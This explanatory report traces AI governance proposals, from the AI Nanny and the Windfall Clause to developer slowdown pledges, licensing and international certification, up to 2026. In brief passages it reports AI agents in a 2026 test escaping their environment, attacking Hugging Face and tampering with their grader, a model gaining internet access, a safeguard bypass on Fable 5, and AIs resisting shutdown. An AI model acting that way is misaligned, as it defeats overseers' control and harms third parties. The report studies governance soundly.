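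Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) summarises their objection. Goertzel's own list of limits supports it. To avoid doing what most people would oppose, the system must understand human judgement well enough to predict it in new situations. To take correction properly, it must recognise when the people correcting it are right. Goertzel conceded that it might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded.

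Goertzel replied that the Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent. That removes one hard problem, but a system with control over the world's robots needs the right goals from the day it starts, and its resistance to changing them would also make any mistake in them hard to correct. Goertzel imagined a critic asking what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw just after the launch, and he answered "Oops."

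He was too quick to dismiss the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. He thought it applied mainly to AIs competing with equals, and the Nanny would have no equals. But the argument applies even without competitors, because people could still try to switch the Nanny off.

Goertzel also assumed that engineers would write an AGI's goals explicitly into its design. He accepted that this might be harder if they copied the brain's structure and only weakly understood how the result worked. Today's frontier models are closer to that case, because developers cannot simply read a trained model's goals from its parameters.

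Goertzel saw two ways the Nanny might be switched on. One group could impose it without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011. He hoped that an open, international project would discourage the developers from adding a secret override for themselves. Turchin and colleagues argue that if one country's AI stopped another country from building its own, this could be an act of war, and that even planning this might provoke a nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman later used similar reasoning to argue against a national race to superintelligence.

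Turchin and colleagues also describe weaker versions of the Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. Another is an "AI police" made up of many narrow systems. These weaker enforcers would be easier for people to control but more likely to miss a clever violation. The hope is that a system can be capable enough to do the job and still be safe to supervise.

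### Ending the period of risk

Daniel Dewey's *Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff* (2015) asked what would make the danger stop. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to overwhelming power that leaves people little time to react. If each AI project carries some risk of a disastrous takeoff, the risks accumulate for as long as people keep starting projects. With n projects and an independent risk p for each,

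chance of avoiding disaster = (1 − p)ⁿ

Fifty projects with a risk of 2% each leave a 36% chance of avoiding disaster. A review board that halved the risk of every project would raise this to about 61%, but the chance would go on falling with each new project. Dewey therefore looked for ways to end the period of risk altogether, and found four:

- **International coordination:** governments jointly prevent dangerous projects.
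- **Sovereign AI:** a superintelligent system acts independently across the world to prevent them.
- **AI-empowered project:** a group of people uses AI to gain enough power to prevent them.
- **Another decisive technological advantage:** a group gains that power from some other technology.

Dewey distinguished a proactive AI, which would stop others from building rivals, from a reactive one, which would only limit the harm from other takeoffs or make them safe. A reactive system would interfere less but would have to respond in time. Three of his four strategies would give one system or group power over everyone else, which is one of the harms that governance is supposed to prevent.

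Turchin and colleagues classify such proposals by how many advanced AIs would eventually exist. They call a solution local if it makes one AI safe and global if it prevents any AI on Earth from being dangerous. The table uses their four groups of global solutions to sort the early proposals.

| Group | How it would prevent disaster | Early proposals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A ban, a delay or control of a scarce input keeps anyone from building it | Wilson's treaty at its strictest; review boards, if every country had them |
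| One AI | A single dominant system prevents dangerous rivals | Goertzel's AI Nanny; Dewey's sovereign AI |
| Many AIs | AIs watch and restrain one another | Goertzel and Pitt's network of AGIs that police other AGIs |
| Humans inside AI | People enhance themselves or become part of the system | Hughes's call for people to augment their own minds |

Shulman's inspectors fit into more than one row, since they could enforce a ban or be part of a network of AIs. Dewey's international coordination could lead to either a ban or a jointly controlled AI.

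Turchin and colleagues rejected a ban on AI because they thought it would deny people great benefits and would fail anyway under the pressure to build AI. A UN agency able to enforce a ban would need much faster and tighter controls than the IAEA has, and would amount to a world government. They expected states to accept such an agency only after a spectacular accident. They also thought the world lacked the coordination to create an AI Nanny. They preferred more modest measures that could spread through the market, such as selling safety tools as a service, like antivirus software. This would not need a treaty, but developers could decline to buy the tools.

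### What large data centres changed

The early authors had reason to think that AGI might need little equipment. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited estimates that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the hardware seemed nearly sufficient, and perhaps only the right software was missing. Once somebody developed it, cheap computers might run thousands or millions of AGIs.

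That comparison concerned the computing power needed to run a mind, but training frontier models turned out to need far more. At full speed, the 2012 supercomputer would have taken about 317 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which US developers had to report training runs under the 2023 order. A small secret group could no longer expect to build a frontier model on ordinary machines, so the belief that AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme became far less plausible.

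In 2019, Turchin and colleagues listed about 200 chip factories and thousands of large computing sites among the scarce inputs that an authority might restrict, but they thought the world might still have enough chips for AGI, particularly in graphics cards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) examined three kinds of nuclear treaty for lessons that would apply to AI developers who depend on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can begin with the buildings and hardware these developers use, without watching every programmer.

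Compute also let regulators avoid having to define AGI, because they could count the operations in a training run without deciding whether the result was AGI. Meanwhile, AI research moved away from the universities on which Yampolskiy and Fox had modelled their review boards. Turchin and colleagues estimated that about ten large companies did most of it. A university committee has no authority over those companies, but a government can supervise ten companies more easily than thousands of academics.

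Large data centres did not solve the problem of countries that stay out of a treaty, because a government can build one openly and refuse to admit inspectors.

The old assumptions about secrecy become more plausible as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 8 × 10²³ after seven years. The cluster of 2,000 chips in the earlier example could then train it in about 11 days. An authority could lower its compute threshold each year, but it would then have to monitor more and more ordinary computing.

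Its other choice would be to slow the improvement of algorithms, which would again mean controlling research and publication. Some recent treaty drafts include limits on research. These limits raise the difficulty that Goertzel and Pitt described, because the same advance in efficiency can make both a harmless model and a dangerous one cheaper to train.

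## Developers' promises to stop competing and share the gains

A company can restrain itself without waiting for a treaty, a new law or an agreed definition of AGI, so voluntary promises looked like the easiest place to start. From 2014 on, researchers and companies drafted several, some about the race to build AGI and others about the profits its owner might make.

### Principles that anyone could sign

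The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, proposed a "common good principle" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under which developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in service of "widely shared ethical ideals". He suggested that researchers and companies could first adopt the principle as a moral commitment, and that governments might later write it into laws and treaties.

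A principle this broad doesn't specify what anyone should do. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to derive policy aims without choosing one moral theory, by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's existing priorities, whatever their politics. They argued, for example, that avoiding a race matters more than usual, and that everyone should get some share of the benefits because everyone alive would bear some of the risk.

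Some of Bostrom and colleagues' suggestions are in tension with the common good principle. They write that if states cannot coordinate, it might be better to favour a path that gives one actor enough power to stabilise the world. People would then have to trust that actor to share the gains.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for AI. The one on race avoidance reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Another restates Bostrom's principle. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded its rival OpenAI, signed the principles. But the race-avoidance principle does not require signatories to do any particular thing at any particular time, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

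### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI was more specific in its 2018 Charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

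The race model suggests that a promise to stop competing should make the race safer. The company that is behind would have to stop, and it has the strongest reason to take risks.

The trigger for OpenAI's promise to stop competing is weak because someone has to judge whether a rival shares the right values, takes safety seriously, and how likely it is to succeed within two years. OpenAI named no outside judge, so it would be assessing a competitor with billions of dollars of its own at stake. It is also hard to tell who is ahead. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. And a company that believes it is about to build AGI first, or already has, never has to stand aside. Greg Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 suggests that OpenAI's leaders saw themselves in roughly that position.

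By then the promise had largely lapsed. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, left it out, though the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Also in April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. That is a promise about who gets to use AI, and a company can keep it without competing any less.

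### The Windfall Clause

Bostrom's 2014 book also suggested a way to share the profits, which EA Forum's *Windfall clause* credits him with proposing first. A company's shareholders would keep its profits up to some very high level, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to humanity as a whole. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a binding contract that companies would sign voluntarily. The large payments would begin if a company's income exceeded "a substantial fraction (e.g., at least 1%) of the world's total economic output".

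They offered illustrative brackets that work like those of an income tax. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes a pre-tax profit of $3 trillion, or 3% of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profits in this bracket | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2 trillion | $400 billion |
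| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company would owe $409 billion, or 13.6% of its profits. Because each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, the company always keeps more by earning more. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made profits equal to about 0.06% of world output that year and would have owed nothing.

The 1% bracket raises little money, but it has two other purposes. It would give the organisation distributing the money, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor, practice while the sums were small. It would also create a record of payments that a court could consider if the company later denied that it had meant to be bound.

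The clause would do less to slow a race. Roussel and colleagues found that a pause became easier to reach if the loser received 30% of the winner's benefits. Under these brackets, a company would give away 30% of its profits only once they reached about 16% of world output, and the money would be spread across the whole world rather than going to its rivals. The winner would also keep control of its AI, so the clause mainly addresses concentrated wealth and only partly addresses concentrated power.

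### What binds a company to its word

The Windfall Clause has an advantage over the Charter because the distributor would be a party to the contract and could sue for the money. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but did not name anyone who could enforce that duty.

Company directors have duties to the company, which raises the question of whether they may promise to give away its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in the United States they may, because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs almost nothing, while the goodwill of employees, customers and governments is worth something now. This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the AI company Anthropic was boasting that year of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If it won a tenth of that market and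 kept a third of the revenue as profit, it would earn $1 trillion, which is 1% of world output in the example above. A board that believed such figures could still make the promise, but could no longer justify it by saying that it cost almost nothing.

OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. It explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that unlimited returns might tempt it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. A company can usually rewrite its own promise unless the promise gives someone else a right to object.

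### What competition law allows

The law that protects consumers from cartels makes some of these promises risky to keep. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. As the law firm's guide Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, a court would analyse an agreement to slow AI development in one of two ways:

- If the court sees a bare agreement to restrict output, the agreement is illegal "per se", and the companies' reasons hardly matter.
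- If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

Good intentions have not protected such agreements in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

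The form of an agreement therefore matters. Holland & Knight contrasts companies that agree to slow down together with companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. The Asilomar call to cooperate on safety standards is closer to the second, safer kind. OpenAI's Charter is harder to classify. If OpenAI decided alone to stop competing, it would not be making an agreement with a competitor, but the "case-by-case agreements" it had in mind might well be agreements not to compete.

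A company may also slow down, provided it really is acting alone. But rivals can exploit this kind of restraint most easily, as in Gan's model.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

This problem became urgent after July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Axios reported in August that the pause would last two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

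Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the July incident and to AI's growing role in building its own successors. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
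3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei conceded that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly including a waiver of antitrust law. He also explained why he had not supported the pause that an open letter called for in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra time would have been of little use.

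Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay, as Common Dreams reported. Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, according to the Associated Press. Competitors do not break the Sherman Act just by expressing similar views, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had reached an agreement. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to stop their chief executives from talking about any shared limit.

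Antitrust specialists disagreed about the remedy. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. He was right about evaluators, since each company can admit them on its own, but companies would need an exemption before agreeing on a common limit on the pace of development.

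On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Their commitments are voluntary and don't limit how fast they develop AI, which avoids the hardest antitrust question. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors would check are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring them.

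Anthropic then went further on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, or later still if security and alignment had not improved enough. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

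The effect on the danger is probably much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This may be partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

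Outsiders cannot easily check even the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes the schedule really did change. In this case, securities law provided a better check than any AI safety commitment.

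Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. Amodei's broadest promise is that, although he believes AI can be built safely, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has the same weakness as OpenAI's Charter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei had not explained how he would find out that he was wrong.

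### Practice for a law, or a substitute for one

Amodei sees voluntary steps as a way to prepare for legislation. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's own measures over time, and his five principles for a federal law include several of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wants voluntary slowdowns to become common "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

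Some evidence supports this view. Within days of one company promising to embed evaluators, a rival did too, and Amodei says that the Accord recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Trying out the idea has therefore also exposed a difficulty that lawmakers will need to deal with.

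Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, thinks voluntary steps are more likely to delay a law. In *Slippery slop*, she compares them with Meta's attempts to oversee itself from about 2018, which she believes were meant mainly to keep regulators away. Years later, jury trials revealed that the company had concealed evidence of harm to children. Khan wrote just after Trump met AI executives at the White House and promised "tremendous self-regulation".

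Khan is less fair to Amodei when she says he wants companies to police themselves with the help of an antitrust exemption. His September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, had called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow down. The magazine objects to the regulation itself, which it expects to create a cartel and crush smaller competitors. Amodei had already said in June that the government should have the power to block dangerous models (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

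Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a violation at an AI company can report it but cannot fine the company or halt a training run.

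The two views are closer than the argument suggests, since Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". They differ over whether promises make a law more likely. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expected a law's prospects to change when Democrats took control of both houses in January. Even a strict American law would not cover Chinese developers, who had signed neither the Accord nor any matching promise to slow down.

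## Licensing developers, from national permits to international certification

Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it beforehand. The authority then judges whether a company is being careful enough, whereas a company that only promises to be careful usually judges itself. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, two US senators and several groups of researchers proposed licences for frontier AI, and one of those groups explained how national licences could lead to a global regime.

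### What a developer would need permission to do

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it, or release it widely. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) added licences for large data centres. The table combines their suggestions.

| | Training a model | Releasing a model | Running a data centre |
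|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | A planned run above a set size, such as 10²⁴ FLOP | A plan to offer the model widely | More than a set number of advanced chips, such as 1,000 |
| What the applicant submits | The training method, data and hardware, with a risk assessment | Results of safety tests | A record of every advanced chip it has bought |
| What it must keep doing | Protect the model from theft and log safety incidents | Meet safety standards and prevent unauthorised copying | Turn away unlicensed projects and report frontier training |

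Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the scheme by Trager and colleagues, the company must first get a licence by showing that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before. It then describes the planned run to its national regulator. The company or outside testers assess what harm the model could do, and the regulator checks that the run takes place on the declared hardware. If the government also licenses releases, the model must pass safety tests before the company can sell it. If the company later ignores the standards, it faces fines, and in serious cases the regulator withdraws its licence.

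Licensing the data centre adds a second check, because a developer who wants to avoid the regulator must also find a data centre willing to break the law. The two example thresholds are fairly well matched, since 1,000 chips at the speed used earlier would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. But a data centre with 900 chips would need no licence and could finish the same run in 32 days. A developer could also split a larger run between several such sites. Trager and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that regulators consider how close together the sites are and how fast their connections are.

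A licence to release a product is the more familiar kind. Drug companies, for example, need one before they can sell a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why a licence to release might not be enough for AI. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use new models internally and give them to outside testers, so a model can do harm before it is released. And a company may never release a model, but use it to invent other products.

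Governments require permission for research and development only in rare cases. The United States certifies experimental aircraft before test flights, and it registers and inspects laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins. Requiring a licence to train a model also gives the regulator a large, expensive training run to judge, which the early review boards lacked.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that only the riskiest AI work justified licensing, and only if weaker measures looked inadequate. They worried that licences would be too heavy a burden for the systems of 2023. A regulator could instead set rules and punish companies that broke them. That is easier for careful developers, but a fine comes too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

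### Altman's agency

Sam Altman had suggested something milder in early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called on the United States and every other government to regulate its development. He wanted a new American agency because he thought existing ones had lost the technology industry's trust.

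Companies would regularly show this agency what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked. Once development passed a certain checkpoint, the agency could require companies to work on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman expected these safeguards to prevent only accidental errors. He also wanted the first superhuman AI to detect any others under development but take no action against them, a much smaller role than Goertzel proposed for his AI Nanny.

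Altman's proposal was not yet a licensing system, because developers did not need permission to start. He relied on the reluctance of investors and large companies to break major laws. He thanked several people, "especially" Dario Amodei, for reading drafts.

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and have the power to "take that license away", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He also proposed specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one, according to Hygonews' transcript of the hearing, for whether it could copy itself and escape. Auditors employed by neither the company nor the agency would check the results. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* quotes him as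 saying, "I think the US should lead here and do things first ..."

Altman left open the choice between licensing and registration. He told senators to consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Under registration, a government learns who is building what but cannot refuse permission. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported an agency to license AI.

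A market leader that calls for licensing invites suspicion, because it can pay for lawyers and safety tests that a new competitor can barely afford, and officials who know less than it does may ask it to help write the rules. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, acknowledged both dangers. They suggested subsidies for small developers, independent experts, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated. These measures would make it harder for companies to buy influence but would do less about the shortage of expertise, because if only a few companies understand frontier models, even an honest regulator has to learn from them.

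Licensing could also harm open models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and change them. Within days of the hearing, OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted on the blog Jabberwocking, that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. This would protect small projects but not open models above the threshold. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they have published it. A regulator can stop a company from selling access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. It would have to make a final decision on an open model before publication, so it would probably refuse licences more often.

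### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined a licensing law in the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023). Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling their data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict rules on conflicts of interest.

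The two senators did not set a pass mark for the tests or say whether a company would need a licence before training a model. They gave GPT-4 as an example of an advanced model, but by 2026 a law covering every model that capable would have covered many cheap models from small companies.

Setting a pass mark would have been difficult in any case because, as Anderljung and colleagues wrote, nobody yet had a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. A government that relies on poor tests may license a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it, and tests written into law are hard to change. But if the government waits for good tests, companies will keep building more capable models without a licence. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that governments begin by paying for better tests and requiring companies to disclose more, and that they protect whistleblowers.

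Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). Three years later, Congress had not passed a licensing law.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Even under a good national licensing system, developers could move to a country that did not require a licence, and governments might weaken their rules to attract them. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked for Microsoft, wanted to prevent this without creating a world regulator.

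Under a proposal called jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify countries that met them. Each government would license its own developers, and the IAIO would check that the country's laws were adequate and that its regulator enforced them. The main attraction is that a country with leading developers could protect their secrets, because it would not have to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

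Members would enforce the standards through trade:

- **Imports:** they would refuse products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country.
- **Exports:** they could refuse to send AI chips, models and other AI products to uncertified countries.
- **Membership:** a country might have to adopt these trade rules itself in order to be certified.

Treaties commonly have the weakness that punishing a violator also hurts the country that does it, so each country hopes another will act. The membership rule deals with this by having every member put the trade rules in its own law beforehand. The punishment then happens by default, and members would have to act together to prevent it. But Trager and colleagues warned that if a large market left the agreement, others might follow.

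The proposals for international certification borrowed much of their design from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground planes itself, but the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if their government falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have similar rules. Similarly, ports may detain ships from countries that fail to meet the standards of the International Maritime Organization.

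Another idea came from the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. It checks whether a country has the right laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 practical results. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" list or a "black" list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. Checking results would matter for AI because a government can copy another country's licensing law in a week but may take years to train people who can enforce it.

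The comparison has limits because a customer can download an AI model from anywhere, while an aeroplane has to land at an airport and a payment has to pass through a bank. A car maker might not know which AI system its supplier used to design a part. Trager and colleagues admitted that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to adapt.

Powerful countries also agree much more about aeroplane safety than about AI. Some might use the IAIO to learn their rivals' technical secrets, some of which the organisation would need to write good standards. Trager and colleagues suggested that the IAIO could sometimes accept a standard recommended by a government without being told why it was necessary. Other governments would have less reason to trust such a standard.

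The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while building its most dangerous system under military control. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in civilian AI and thought military agreements would take longer.

### How a country could lose its certificate and regain it

Ardenia, a hypothetical medium-sized country, has a licensing law, a small regulator and a data centre with 5,000 advanced chips. Its companies sell AI design software abroad. The IAIO's auditors discover that a company has trained a model above the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold without a licence, and that the regulator has never inspected the data centre. The law is adequate but nobody enforces it, so the IAIO withdraws Ardenia's certificate.

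The other members' trade laws now take effect. Foreign suppliers stop sending chips to Ardenia, and its companies can no longer sell their software in member countries. Car makers in those countries must also stop using the software, because the import rule covers the whole supply chain. The refusal gives Ardenia's government a strong financial reason to intervene, but it does not stop anyone from using or improving the unlicensed model, because the 5,000 chips already in Ardenia keep working.

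Ardenia's government asks to be readmitted. The IAIO sends experts to train the country's regulator, and offers to monitor Ardenian companies itself while the government keeps the power to punish them. Ardenia stops the unlicensed project, inspects the data centre and passes a second audit, and trade resumes. Trager and colleagues point to a similar case in aviation. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety concern, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved it.

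Ardenia gives in because it needs foreign chips and customers. As in Belfield's plan, a country that makes its own chips could hold out much longer, especially if it has a large home market. Members would also suffer if they refused a leading AI power's products. Certification is therefore likely to work best on countries behind the leaders in AI and worst on those most likely to build AGI first.

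Trager and colleagues suggested that a small group of countries could start the IAIO and admit others later. Such a group could act quickly and share secrets more easily, but other countries might see its standards as an attempt to keep them behind. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would set a timetable, with agreement on the IAIO's structure within six months. The Bletchley summit took place in November 2023, but the IAIO had not been created by December 2026.

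### European and American rules that stop short of a licence

Of the rules that governments adopted, the EU's AI Act came closest to a licence. A developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine the developer and restrict or recall the model. But the developer does not need approval before training or selling the model, so the Commission has to find a problem before it can act.

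California and New York chose lighter rules that don't require developers to hold a licence. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, imposes similar duties.

Even these rules met opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws and asked for federal legislation to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). According to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), the order did not cancel any state law. But it led to a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it made about $21 billion of broadband funding conditional on states having no "onerous" AI laws.

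In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expected reporting requirements to develop gradually into risk assessments and then into approval before training. American practice moved towards approval in 2026, but by a different route.

### The order of June 2026 and the withdrawal of two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. This alarmed the Trump administration, which had until then opposed most AI regulation. On 2 June Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before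 giving them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, and critics had warned that voluntary review might turn into licensing. The final order states that nothing in the section on this process authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

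The US government imposed the export controls because of a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly used the technique to make the model perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. An unnamed White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It added that no developer could prevent every such trick, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

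The dispute shows why licensing needs an agreed pass mark. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its launch, but they had no public rule for how serious a weakness must be before a model has to come off the market.

On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In return, it agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

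Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of to everyone. Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier, called this "bad news". The government approved a general release on 8 July.

### Had the United States begun to license models?

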